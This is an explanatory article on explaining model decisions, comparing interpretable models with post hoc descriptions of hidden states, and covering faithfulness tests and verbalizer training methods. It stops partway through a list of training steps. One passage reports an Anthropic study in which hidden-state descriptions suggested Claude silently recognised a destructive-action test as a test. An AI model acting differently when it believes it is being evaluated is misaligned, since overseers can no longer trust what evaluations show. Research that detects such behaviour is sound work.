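# Explanations generated from hidden states and intrinsically interpretable models: faithfulness, complexity and the cost in accuracy

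## Two ways to explain a model's decision

A machine-learning model is a program that learns from examples to make predictions. Its developers collect past cases with their correct answers, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model to match those answers as closely as possible. Lenders use such models to rate credit, hospitals to look for tumours in scans, and courts to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. People affected by these predictions often want to know the reasons for them.

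Developers can explain a model's decisions in two ways. In post hoc explanation, they train whatever model predicts best and then apply a separate procedure that explains its decisions but plays no part in making them. In the newest form of this approach, a language model takes the numbers inside the finished model as input and describes them in words. Alternatively, developers can build an intrinsically interpretable model, which computes its predictions with parts that a person can read and follow. In both cases, the explanation is worth having only if it is faithful, meaning that it correctly states what the model computed and what the output depended on. An explanation is plausible if it convinces its reader, whether or not it is faithful.

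### Inside a neural network

Most of today's capable models are neural networks, which compute in layers. Take a toy network that receives two facts about a loan applicant: debt as a share of income (0.45) and years at the current address (0.5). Its first layer might compute two new numbers:

max(0, 3 × 0.45 − 0.5) = 0.85
max(0, 2 × 0.5 − 0.45) = 0.55

Training sets the multipliers, or weights. The max(0, …) step turns negative results into zero. Without such a step, a stack of layers would be equivalent to one weighted sum. The list (0.85, 0.55) is the network's hidden state, or activation, at that layer. The next layer might then use this list to compute 2 × 0.85 − 0.55 = 1.15. The network refuses the loan if this final number is above 1.

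Language models do the same thing on a much larger scale. Nearly all of them are transformers, a design that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe as a shared channel to which every layer adds something. The model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a long list of numbers. Each layer then updates every list with two operations: attention, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and a small network called an MLP, which transforms each position separately. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the hidden state after layer ℓ is

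h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ),

where h′_ℓ is the sum once attention has made its contribution. There is one hidden state for each position at each layer. After the last layer the model multiplies the hidden state by a separate set of weights for every token in its vocabulary. That yields one score per token, and the scores determine how likely each token is to come next. If the text is a loan application that ends with "Decision:", the likeliest token might be "refuse".

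Nobody can read the reason for that token off the hidden states. Even in the toy network, neither 0.85 nor 0.55 stands for debt or for address, since each mixes the two. In a large model the mixing is far worse. Barez and colleagues describe a readable unit as, for example, a number that is large whenever "blue" appears in the text, stays near zero otherwise, and shifts the output towards or away from blue things when a researcher changes it. Many units instead respond strongly to several apparently unrelated concepts, a property called polysemanticity. One proposed cause is superposition, the hypothesis that a model packs more features into a hidden state than the state has numbers, so that features overlap. Barez and colleagues treat this as unproven, partly because polysemantic units can arise even when there are enough units for every feature. They add that in the channel between layers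 nothing ties a concept to a particular number, and that some of the concepts a network uses may have no human name, which matters for any method meant to put hidden states into words.

Researchers often use two tools to find out what information hidden states contain. A probe is a simple classifier trained on hidden states to test whether they contain particular information, such as whether an applicant has high debt. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry will match one recognisable concept.

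### Where the distinction comes from

The current distinction between the two kinds of explanation comes largely from two papers. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers called models interpretable without saying what they meant, and sorted the meanings into two groups: transparency, which concerns how the model works, and post hoc explanation, which concerns what else one can learn from the model and need not reveal its mechanism. Post hoc explanation is attractive because it can be added to an opaque model without reducing predictive performance. Lipton observed that human explanations are also post hoc, since people may well make a decision by one process and explain it by another.

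One of Lipton's examples is a precursor of the methods that now describe hidden states. Krening and colleagues trained one model to choose actions and a second to turn the first model's internal state into a verbal explanation of its strategy. The second model was trained on explanations from human players, so its output could sound like a player's reasoning and still misdescribe why the first model acted. Lipton warned that developers who optimise explanations to satisfy people may, deliberately or not, produce misleading ones.

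*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) recommends using an interpretable model from the start where a decision can seriously harm someone. By an "explanation" Rudin meant a second, simpler model that reproduces most of the behaviour of the first. If this copy were perfect, it could replace the original. Otherwise it is wrong about some cases, and a user cannot tell which. An interpretable model avoids this problem because it supplies its own explanation.

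Rudin's argument is strongest against explanations that are themselves predictive models. A sentence about one hidden state doesn't predict the outcome for the next applicant, so it can be true even if it omits almost everything the network did. A weaker but important objection still applies, which is that an explanation produced by a separate procedure is not guaranteed to match the network's computation.

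Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, count a model as intrinsically interpretable if its readable components are part of the computation that produces the output, so that changing one of them directly changes the output. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, instead reserve "inherently interpretable" for models that are readable without special effort, and use "ante hoc" for networks whose designers had to add something, such as a layer of named concepts. Gao and colleagues call such networks intrinsically interpretable too. They also include hybrids in which some information bypasses the readable part, although the explanation then matches the computation less closely.

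The usual example of an intrinsically interpretable model is the decision tree, a set of questions about the input in which each answer leads to another question or to a final prediction. Training uses past cases to choose the questions, and the answers for a new case trace a single path to its prediction. Each question can be written in plain text. Lipton's example picks out patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. But Lipton denied that trees are intrinsically interpretable, because a sufficiently deep tree is harder for a person to take in than a compact neural network.

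A knowledge graph offers another kind of readable path. In the simplest definition collected in *Knowledge Graphs* (2020), its nodes represent entities and its edges represent relationships between them. Each fact it stores is a triple of head, relation and tail, such as "Tim Berners-Lee, has invented, WWW", the example in *Domain-specific Knowledge Graphs* (2020). A program that answers a question by following these edges can print the path it took.

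### Descriptions of hidden states and written reasoning

The post hoc method that has changed most in recent years is the verbalizer, a language model that takes the hidden state of another model (the target model) as input and writes text about it (a description). Some verbalizers answer questions. *Activation Oracles* (2025), for example, trains language models to answer arbitrary queries about a hidden state. Others write free-form descriptions, such as the natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). A verbalizer's user does not have to decide in advance which concept to look for, as a probe's user does, and anyone can read the output. But a verbalizer also has knowledge of its own, and *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025)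 points out how hard it is to tell whether the information in a description comes from the target model or the verbalizer.

A verbalizer's description differs from a model's own written reasoning, though the two are easily confused. The description comes from a separate model and concerns a single hidden state, and in ordinary use the target model never receives it. Written reasoning, or chain of thought, is the series of intermediate steps that many language models write before they answer. The target model generates these steps one token at a time, and each token becomes input for the tokens that follow, so the steps can influence the answer. Even so, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) caution in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that such text may offer a plausible reason unrelated to the computation that produced the answer.

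The two texts can also conflict. The AI company Anthropic tested whether its language model Claude would take destructive actions, such as deleting important files, while writing code. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), descriptions of the hidden states showed signs that the model had recognised the exercise as a test 16% of the time, although Claude never wrote that it had. It is unclear which text to believe, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they have no ground truth for what the model had recognised. They relied on indirect checks, and found, for instance, that the signs became rarer when they rewrote the test material to be more realistic. They also found descriptions that made false claims about the text the target model had just processed, which is a reason for caution about claims that nobody can check against a text.

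### One loan, refused twice

Lenders face this choice when they assess credit applicants. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its models with logistic regression, which scores an applicant by a weighted sum of features, and Lipton notes that it cites interpretability as a reason. The revised 2018 version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* mentions loans, among other decisions, in its opening. A rejected applicant may want the reason in order to make a stronger application next time or to contest a refusal based on a mistake, and a false reason would help with neither.

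Suppose a lender uses a decision tree with two questions. The lender first refuses applicants whose debt exceeds 40% of income, then refuses any remaining applicants who have spent under one year at their current address, and lends to the rest. One applicant has debt at 45% of income and has spent six months at the current address. The lender refuses this applicant at the first question and writes, "refused because debt exceeds 40% of income".

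That sentence is true because the comparison it mentions is the step that produced the refusal. The applicant can redo the comparison by hand. The tree also shows what the sentence leaves out. If the applicant paid the debt down to 30% of income and applied again the next day, the tree would still produce a refusal, this time because of the address. The explanation describes how the model works, but it doesn't show that the 40% threshold is sensible or fair, and the model may be poor at predicting who repays.

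Suppose a second lender gives the same data to a large language model, which reads the application as text and also refuses it. A verbalizer takes one of the model's hidden states and writes "refused because of high debt".

This sentence is true of the decision only if the refusal depended on the applicant's high debt. Testing that requires changing the debt, or the network's internal record of it, and seeing whether the decision responds as the sentence implies. Confirming the debt on the application form is not enough, and neither is using a probe to find it in the hidden state. As Madsen and colleagues put it, a probe shows that information is decodable, not that the model uses it. The network may have refused only because of the six months at the address, while its hidden state still contained the debt figure. The verbalizer may even have produced the sentence from general knowledge,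 since lenders often refuse people with high debts.

### The supposed trade-off

The reasons for a tree's decisions are easy to check, but people usually choose other models for their accuracy. Mumuni and Mumuni include a familiar kind of chart, with rule sets, trees and linear models at the readable but less accurate end and deep neural networks at the other. They add a caveat often missing from such charts, which is that this trade-off assumes complex problems, and simple models are competitive on simpler ones.

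Rudin calls the general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. She criticises a similar chart that DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, included in the announcement of its explainable AI programme. The chart shows accuracy falling smoothly as explainability rises, but it is not based on data and its axes have no units. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Garouani, Mothe and colleagues, 2025) still describes one camp that takes the inverse relationship for granted and another that considers it uncommon in practice. Gao and colleagues write that models transparent by construction typically lacked the expressive power for complex language tasks, though they think newer designs have changed this.

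There is good reason to expect an interpretable model to be somewhat less accurate. Requiring that people be able to follow every part of a model reduces its capacity, the range of input-output functions it can represent. For example, the two-question tree above cannot express a policy in which ten years at the same address make up for a debt of 42%. This limit reduces the lender's accuracy only if long-settled people with moderately high debts repay more often than other people with the same debts.

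Trustworthy explanations would not require a less accurate model if descriptions of an unaltered network turned out to be reliable, or if interpretable models could match opaque ones on the tasks people need them for.

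## What makes an explanation faithful

Researchers need to judge an explanation's faithfulness, or how reliably it describes the network, separately from its plausibility, or how convincing it sounds. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complain that many researchers conflated the two and tested plausibility when they meant to test faithfulness. Like Lipton, Jacovi and Goldberg warn about training systems on human-written explanations to explain a model, because such training rewards plausibility and does not guarantee faithfulness.

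Mistaking a plausible explanation for a faithful one can do harm. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a reason, and believes the reason reflects how the model reached its prediction. A plausible but unfaithful reason may be the worst outcome here, because the judge will act on it.

Human ratings do not show whether an explanation is faithful, because people cannot tell whether it matches a computation they don't understand, and if they did understand the computation they would not need the explanation. If an explanation helps users make better decisions, that is also only weak evidence that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when its prediction is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the predictions with highlighted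 content words and would make better decisions, although every highlight misstated what the model had relied on.

They hold interpretable models to the same standard, so a claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" has to be verified. Some researchers had treated attention weights, which determine how much a network draws on each position in a text, as a built-in explanation of the network's output, but later work cast doubt on whether those weights were faithful.

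### Three claims about one refusal

In the loan example, a verbalizer wrote "refused because of high debt" about a language model's decision. A reader could take three claims from that sentence:

- The application stated that the applicant had high debt.
- The model's hidden state contained that information.
- The refusal depended on it.

Only the claim about dependence gives the applicant a reason for the refusal, and it can be false when the other two are true.

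A small change to the toy network shows how. Its first layer turned a debt of 0.45 and half a year at the current address into the hidden state (0.85, 0.55). Suppose that training had left this layer alone but produced a different last step, which adds the first number to three times the second and refuses the loan if the total is below 5:

0.85 + 3 × 0.55 = 2.5

This total is five times the number of years at the address, because the debt has cancelled out. An applicant with six months at the address gets 2.5 whether the debt is 17% of income or 100%. Yet a probe can still recover the debt exactly from the same hidden state:

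0.4 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.45

If the applicant paid the debt down to 30% of income, the hidden state would become (0.40, 0.70). The probe would correctly read 0.30, but the network would still compute 2.5 and refuse the loan.

Trained networks also contain information that doesn't help with their task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense. Tense could not help with the task because it never varied. Yet probes identified the tense of new sentences from the models' internal representations with 78% to 83% accuracy, where guessing would score 50%. They did about as well on models trained with mixed tenses. Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the models started with. Accuracy fell to between 60% and 63% for models that started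 with random vectors.

A more direct test is to remove the information and measure the effect. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained tiny transformers to close nested brackets in the right order. Probes could partly recover how deeply the brackets were nested, with a correlation of about 0.67 between predicted and true depth. On the harder versions of the task, removing the directions that the probes had found did not reduce accuracy at all. Blocking the single attention link from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket reduced accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link reduced it by about one point. The result comes from two-layer models. In further experiments, Sharma and colleagues also found that the removed directions probably do help determine where the network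 attends. So when removing information doesn't reduce accuracy, this shows that the network can do without the information, but not that it never uses it.

In a larger model, the separation between what a probe can decode and what the model uses is a matter of degree. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), Tiwari, Davis and colleagues instructed the language model Gemma-2-9B to give false answers to true-or-false questions and studied a probe for truthfulness in it. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the hidden states into features and then removed selected ones. Some features mattered both to the probe and, by a mathematical estimate, to the model's answer. Removing 16 of these changed 13% of the answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing features that only the probe weighted heavily changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The gap between the shared features and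 the probe-only features was smaller (12% against 8.5%) when they were chosen on one half of the data and tested on the other. The separation also varies between models. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), two Llama models scored fairly high both on decoding relations between concepts and on how much the decoded directions controlled predictions, while Qwen3 14B often scored reasonably on decoding but poorly on control.

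The opposite mismatch also occurs. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the middle layers, the hidden states at the objects' positions influenced the count, but probes read the count from them poorly. In the final layers, probes read the count well at the same positions, but those states no longer affected the answer. A probe's failure to find information therefore does not prove that the hidden state had no influence.

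Even a correct claim about what a model depends on concerns only the model. If a lender's model relies on debt, a faithful explanation will show that, but this doesn't mean debt causes people to default. Debt might predict default only because people with unstable incomes tend to borrow more and default more often. Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that neither a more accurate model nor a more faithful explanation can close this gap between what a model relies on and what causes the outcome. Accuracy compares the model's predictions with outcomes, and faithfulness compares the explanation with the model. Neither shows how the outcomes come about, so evidence on that has to come from elsewhere, such as experiments or established theory.

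### Five conditions

The most explicit recent standard comes from Madsen and colleagues, who designed a language model to meet it. They call a model inherently interpretable if its training procedure ensures five things:

- Nativeness: the variables that the explanation names are part of the computation that produces the output.
- Agreement: the explanation correctly predicts, within a set tolerance, how the output changes when someone changes those variables or the input.
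- Validity: training has prepared the model for changes of that kind.
- Interpretation: the human description of each variable accurately states what the variable encodes.
- Coverage: the named variables account for at least a set share of the prediction, and the explanation reports the remainder as unexplained.

The standard applies to particular questions about an output. It does not require that people understand every part of the network.

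Agreement has a precise form. Let ℓ_y be the score that the model gives to output y. Someone uses the explanation alone to predict how much a change will move this score, then makes the change, runs the model again and records the actual movement. The explanation passes if

|Δℓ_y − Δ̂ℓ_y| ≤ ξ,

where Δℓ_y is the observed change, Δ̂ℓ_y is the predicted change and ξ is the tolerance.

The original toy network computed a refusal score of 1.15 and refused anyone above 1. Suppose an explanation attributes 0.07 of the score to each percentage point of debt. It predicts that cutting the debt from 45% to 30% will lower the score by 1.05. Running the network with the lower debt gives 2 × 0.40 − 0.70 = 0.10, which is 1.05 lower, so the error is zero. The same explanation would be wrong by 1.05 for the altered network, where cutting the debt does not change the score.

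The tolerance makes faithfulness a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg had called for this because they expected no explanation of a complex model to be strictly faithful, and they wanted a way to say when one was faithful enough for a given task or kind of input. But someone has to choose the tolerance, and even a small tolerance can be too loose. The applicant's score of 1.15 is only 0.15 above the threshold, so with a tolerance of 0.2, an explanation could pass and still be wrong about whether a smaller debt would have secured the loan.

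Validity is necessary because a network produces some output for any input, however strange. Researchers often measure a word's importance by replacing it with a blank or a random word. If the model wasn't trained on inputs with such replacements, its output may change more because the input is odd than because the word is missing. Madsen and colleagues address this by hiding words at random during training, so that the model learns to handle their absence.

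They group nativeness, agreement and validity as causal faithfulness, meaning that the explanation is right about what a variable does. Interpretation and coverage make up semantic faithfulness, meaning that the words describe the variable accurately and the named variables explain enough of the output to be useful. An explanation can succeed at one and fail at the other. In an example from Madsen and colleagues, a variable labeled "sports" also encodes gender. The explanation might predict the exact effect of changing the variable, but a reader would still not learn that gender played a part.

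Madsen and colleagues require only agreement and validity for faithfulness, as distinct from inherent interpretability, so a post hoc explanation of a finished network could be faithful. They object that ordinary training gives no assurance that it will be. The formula also does not apply directly to free text. "Refused because of high debt" contains no number, so nobody can compute its error until someone turns it into a prediction, for example that this applicant's refusal score would fall if the debt were 30%.

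### Whether a separate explanation must be wrong

Rudin argues that the trouble with post hoc explanations goes deeper than a lack of testing. For a short list of rules that imitates a network's credit decisions, her argument runs as follows:

1. If the rules matched everything that the network computes, they would be the network in another form, and the lender could use them instead.
2. The lender wants an explanation because the network is too complicated to follow. The rules therefore have to be simpler, and they cannot match it everywhere.
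3. So the rules misrepresent the network for some applicants.
4. The lender cannot tell which applicants those are.
5. So the lender cannot trust what the rules imply about any particular refusal.

Rudin gives the example of an explanation that agrees with the original model 90% of the time and is therefore wrong 10% of the time. She concludes that a user who cannot trust the explanation cannot trust the original model either.

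The first step depends on what "matched" means. Two models can make the same predictions for different reasons, and Rudin gives an example. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history and make no explicit use of race. All three are correlated in the data, so a separate model could reproduce most of the predictions with the rule that a person will be arrested "because they are black". It would imitate the original accurately while relying on a factor the original never used. In her view, the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it built a linear model of COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use, and concluded from it that COMPAS depended on race. High agreement on predictions is therefore not enough for faithfulness. The case against imitation models is stronger than the 90% example suggests, because the explanation may be wrong even when the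 two models agree.

The usual objection is that a simpler account can leave things out and still be true, as the decision tree's one-line reason did. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, goes further and argues that even falsehoods can be harmless. The ideal gas law falsely assumes that gas particles do not interact, but at low pressure and high temperature the interactions have almost no effect on how pressure, volume and temperature are related. Ignoring them makes it easier to see what does have an effect. Sullivan adopts the view that a good simplification distorts only what makes no difference to the result.

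She contrasts the gas law with a model from the Dutch health institute RIVM. To save computation, the model treated nitrogen pollution from roads as spreading only 5 km and pollution from farms as spreading much further. It therefore attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the institute later removed the simplification. An explanation that cites the applicant's debt when only the address counted has the same fault, since it distorts exactly what the applicant needs to know. Sullivan defends simplified explanations in principle, but she concludes that leading methods often fail this test, both those that score the importance of each feature and those that look for the smallest change that would reverse a decision.

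In *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, Oh (2024) presents a dilemma: a complete account of a complex model would be as opaque as the model, and a simple account must contain some falsehood. Oh accepts the simple account, provided its users remain aware of where it departs from the model. That condition is hard to meet. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) points out that users of an approximation have to know where it is accurate and where it breaks down, and that explanation research had generally avoided finding this out. Physicists know that the ideal gas law fails at high pressure and use other equations there, but a lender with a one-sentence account of a neural network has no comparable guide to when that account fails.

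So the argument depends largely on its fourth step, a claim about what users know and could change. A lender could test a method on many past refusals to learn how often it fails and for what kind of applicant. For a single refusal, the lender could run the network again with a different debt figure. Logic gives the lender good reason not to trust a post hoc explanation that nobody has tested, but it does not by itself make all post hoc explanations untrustworthy.

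### What the tests can show

No test directly compares an explanation with a model's reasoning, so researchers rely on indirect measures. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the results of these measures can vary across tasks and models.

Intervention, such as changing the applicant's debt and running the model again, most directly tests whether a decision depends on a factor. The result can mislead when a decision has two sufficient reasons. In the two-question tree, a smaller debt did not reverse the refusal, because the short stay at the address was enough to cause it. A tester who stopped there would wrongly conclude that debt played no part. Repeating the test on an applicant with five years at the address would correct the mistake, because changing that applicant's debt reverses the decision.

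Changing a hidden state is riskier than changing a form. The altered toy network, for example, does not use debt. To lower the recorded debt to 30%, a researcher might shift the hidden state along the probe's weights until the probe reads 0.30. The state becomes (0.55, 0.40), and the network's total drops from 2.5 to 1.75, as if the network used debt. The total drops because the edit also shortens the recorded stay at the address from six months to about four. An actual repayment would have produced (0.40, 0.70) and left the total unchanged. Tiwari and colleagues note that an intervention should remove all of the target information and leave unrelated information intact.

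A variant of this test uses a decoy, a feature that the model has no reason to rely on. In *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models on data in which one feature was random noise, then made that feature track the models' output at test time. They applied several explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, which score each input feature's contribution to a prediction. Both tended to give the decoy undue importance. A method that does this has clearly failed, but one that ignores the decoy may still fail in other cases.

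Another kind of test measures whether an explanation helps people predict the model's behavior. *A Constraints-Based Approach to Fully Interpretable Neural Networks for Detecting Learner Behaviors* (Pinto and Paquette, 2025) describes two such tests. In forward simulation, people predict the output for a given input. In counterfactual simulation, they say how an input would have to change to alter the output. Pinto and Paquette consider both rigorous tests of faithfulness that also show whether people can understand the explanation.

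When a test asks readers to predict a model's decisions from an explanation, it should use changed applications, because an explanation such as "Refused because of high debt" gives away the original decision. The tester also needs a second group that works without the explanation, because readers may predict well just from knowing how lenders usually behave. Success shows that the explanation carries usable information about the model's behaviour on the cases tested, but not that the model used the factors named, because a correlated factor can predict just as well. Readers can also fail when the explanation is true but incomplete. For example, someone told that the decision tree refused the applicant because debt exceeded 40% might wrongly expect a loan at 30%.

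A verbalizer can write a likely reason without using the hidden state, so the tester also needs to compare it with a language model that sees only the text of the application and the decision. The tester asks this model for the reason. If it writes "high debt" as often as the verbalizer does, and is right as often, the verbalizer's sentence is no evidence that it read anything from the hidden state. The sentence may still be true, since obvious guesses often are. If the verbalizer does better than this baseline, and the two language models are otherwise alike, the extra information probably came from the hidden state. Even then, the refusal may not have depended on that information.

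## How language models are trained to describe hidden states

The methods below don't change the target model or give it the description. Any match between the description and the target's prediction must therefore come from the verbalizer's training, so it matters whether each method used the target's own output in that training.

### Labels for single neurons

The approach grew out of attempts to label neurons, the individual numbers inside a network's MLPs. In 2023, Bills and colleagues set out to label every neuron in the language model GPT-2 XL. For each neuron, they collected passages that gave it a high value and had GPT-4, a stronger model, write a label for what the passages had in common. To score the label, they had a language model use it to predict the neuron's value at each token of a text, then compared the predictions with the real values. Feldhus and Kopf (2025) report in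 *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* that only 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons scored at least 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. They add that a high score may be due more to the predicting model's skill than to the label.

GPT-4 worked from passages of text and received no hidden states. Its labels summarise what a neuron responds to across many texts, so they are too general to explain a single refusal. The score also did not depend on GPT-2 XL's output, so a label could score perfectly even if the neuron had no influence on the next token.

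### Inserting a hidden state into another prompt

A language model can also describe its own hidden states without extra training. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, set out a procedure with four steps:

1. Run the model on the original text, such as a loan application, and copy the hidden state at one position and layer.
2. Write a second prompt that contains a placeholder, such as "Tell me facts about X".
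3. Run the model on the second prompt and, at a chosen layer, overwrite the hidden state at X with the copied one.
4. Let the model complete the remaining layers and write its reply.

The second prompt can also run on a larger model, in which case a learned function first converts the hidden state to suit that model.

The second prompt does not contain the loan application, so the reply can use information from the application only if it is in the copied state. But Ghandeharioun and colleagues caution that the remaining layers can add information that was not in the copied state.

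Ghandeharioun and colleagues judged their method by whether it recovered known answers. On twelve tasks that involved extracting facts and common-sense attributes, it clearly beat trained probes on six and did about as well on five. The replies also showed how the interpretation of a name changed across layers. At the last token of "Alexander the Great", early layers gave Great Britain, later ones the Great Depression, and only after that the king. One test used the model's own output as the answer key, though nobody trained a verbalizer on it. The researchers tried to recover, from a hidden state partway through the network, the token that the model would go on to predict. From about layer 10 upwards, their method did this better than methods that convert the state directly into token scores.

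Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, developed much the same idea at about the same time. Their second prompt presents the placeholder as a message and has the model summarise it. They noticed that the model often carried on past what the hidden state contained. Given a state that held only "Mount Everest", for instance, it might write that Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction. So they scored each word of the description:

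relevancy = P(word | prompt, earlier words, hidden state) − P(word | prompt, earlier words)

If the model writes "debt" with probability 0.50 when it has the hidden state and 0.45 when it doesn't, the relevancy is 0.05, so the state has little effect on that word's probability.

To test the descriptions, Chen and colleagues used short passages from text-based games and had the model choose which of two conditions an object was in. It chose correctly 60% to 80% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing, and was more accurate with later layers. A linear probe trained on 100 examples performed equally well.

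### Training on questions and answers

Both methods give a model an unfamiliar kind of input, a hidden state from one computation inserted into the middle of another. Barez and colleagues describe LatentQA as a remedy because it trains a verbalizer specifically to turn hidden states into text.

Such training needs hidden states whose content somebody already knows. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, obtained them by planting the content. A language model writes an instruction for the target, such as to talk like a pirate, along with questions and answers about it. The target then processes a conversation under that instruction while the researchers record its hidden states. Some of these states come from the user's message alone, so the verbalizer has to detect the instruction from its effect on later positions. The verbalizer starts as a copy of the target. It receives the hidden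 states h and a question q, such as "What is the assistant's tone?", and training adjusts its weights to reduce

L = −log p(a | h, q),

where a is the prepared answer. The loss is small when the verbalizer considers that answer likely.

The prepared answer is based on the instruction, regardless of how the target behaves. If the target was told to talk like a pirate but replied in plain English, the correct answer in the training data would still be that it talks like a pirate. A verbalizer trained this way learns to report the target's instructions, which usually but not always match its behaviour.

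Karvonen and colleagues broadened this training in *Activation Oracles*. They used about a million examples of three kinds:

- questions about planted instructions, taken from LatentQA
- yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive or a statement is true
- requests to predict up to 20 tokens just before or after the passage that the hidden states came from

They also changed how the hidden state enters the verbalizer. Instead of overwriting the placeholder's state h, they add the target's state v to it after the second layer:

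h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

Here ‖h‖ is the length of the list h, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The formula rescales v to the same length as h, so that hidden states from different layers arrive at a similar strength. Training took only 10 hours on one high-end graphics processor for a model with 8 billion weights.

These examples also leave out the target's output. For a question about whether a statement is true, the label is the correct answer, even if the target gets it wrong. The tokens to be predicted come from existing text, so the right answer is what the writer wrote next, even if the target would have written something else. Karvonen and colleagues tested their verbalizers on harder questions, such as identifying a secret word that a model had learned to hint at but never say. The verbalizers matched or beat the best alternative on three of four such audits.

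Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, found that the resulting answers were often vague or invented, and suspected that the LatentQA questions were the cause. Many of these questions ask for details of a long prompt that may be hard to recover from a hidden state, so a verbalizer can learn to guess. They replaced them with questions about the target's own written reasoning. A second language model splits a piece of this reasoning in two and writes a question about the later part. It chooses a question that is hard to answer from the earlier part's text but might be answerable from its hidden states. On their own benchmark, where zero is chance, this change alone raised the score from 0.244 to 0.310. Together with other changes, such as supplying hidden states from five layers, it raised the score to 0.435. They nonetheless call the gains in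 capability marginal and regard the answers' greater specificity as the main benefit.

With these questions, the target's output does affect the training signal, because the right answer depends on what the target went on to write. The verbalizer learns to predict that text. To do so, it could use anything in the hidden state that tends to precede such text, whether or not the target relied on it.

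Researchers can train a model to describe causes by taking the labels from interventions. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, ran a target model on a question that included a hint such as "Hint: B", then ran it again without the hint. They trained a second model to predict whether the target's answer would change, and to what. In other examples, they overwrote a hidden state from "Paris is the capital of" with one from "Rome is the capital of" and trained the second model to predict the target's new output. A lender could build the same kind of data by deleting the debt from thousands of applications and recording each new decision. A claim that debt mattered would then count as correct only if deleting it had changed the target's decision. But someone has to choose the interventions in advance, so this training does not produce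 open-ended descriptions of whatever a hidden state contains.

Li and colleagues compared a trained model with the untrained method of Chen and colleagues. Both described entries from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, and a language model judged how well the descriptions matched existing labels. The trained model scored 76 out of 100 and the untrained one 40. For complete hidden states, which have no such labels, Li and colleagues used a different measure and found a much smaller gap, 50 against 43. Training helped most on the type of input used in training.

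### Natural language autoencoders

Nobody knows everything an ordinary hidden state contains, so nobody can write the correct description of one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic therefore trained verbalizers without correct descriptions. Their natural language autoencoder, released in May 2026, scores a description by how well a second model can recover the hidden state from it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares this with a sparse autoencoder, which represents the hidden state as a list of dictionary entries instead of English text.

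The method starts from three copies of one language model, as Anthropic explains. One copy is the target, whose weights stay frozen. The others become the verbalizer and the reconstructor:

hidden state h → verbalizer → description z → reconstructor → estimate ĥ

The verbalizer's prompt states that it contains a vector from a language model and asks for four or five short passages describing the vector. The verbalizer receives h, multiplied by a fixed factor, in place of one token's usual input. It has no access to the text the target was processing. It writes its description one token at a time, up to about 500 tokens.

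The reconstructor sees only the description. It has the same design as the target but stops at layer ℓ, the layer that h came from. To produce ĥ, it applies a learned affine map to its own hidden state at the last token, computing each number in ĥ as a weighted sum plus a constant. Stopping at layer ℓ makes sense because the reconstructor has to reproduce the target's hidden states at that layer. The later layers, which turn hidden states into predictions, therefore have no role in the training.

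Both models learn to reduce the average squared error,

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²,

which adds up the squared differences between the numbers in h and ĥ. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first scale every hidden state to length 1.

Starting from plain copies of the target made training unstable, and the verbalizer wrote nonsense because it had never received a mid-network hidden state as an input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began with a warm start of ordinary supervised training. They cut off passages of text at random points and recorded the target's hidden state at the last token. They had Claude Opus 4.5 read each passage and list the features that a language model would be "thinking about" to predict what came next. For a passage on Korean history that broke off at "the Annals of the Jos", Claude's list included the need to complete the name of the Joseon dynasty. The verbalizer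 learned to write these lists from the hidden states, and the reconstructor learned to recover the hidden states from the lists.

Claude had only the text, not the target model's hidden state or actual prediction, so its summaries, which concerned prediction, were informed guesses about the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases and note that the summaries' style persisted through the rest of training.

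**Joint training.** After the warm start, no further summaries are needed. Each training step works as follows:

1. The target processes a batch of texts, and the researchers record hidden states at layer ℓ.
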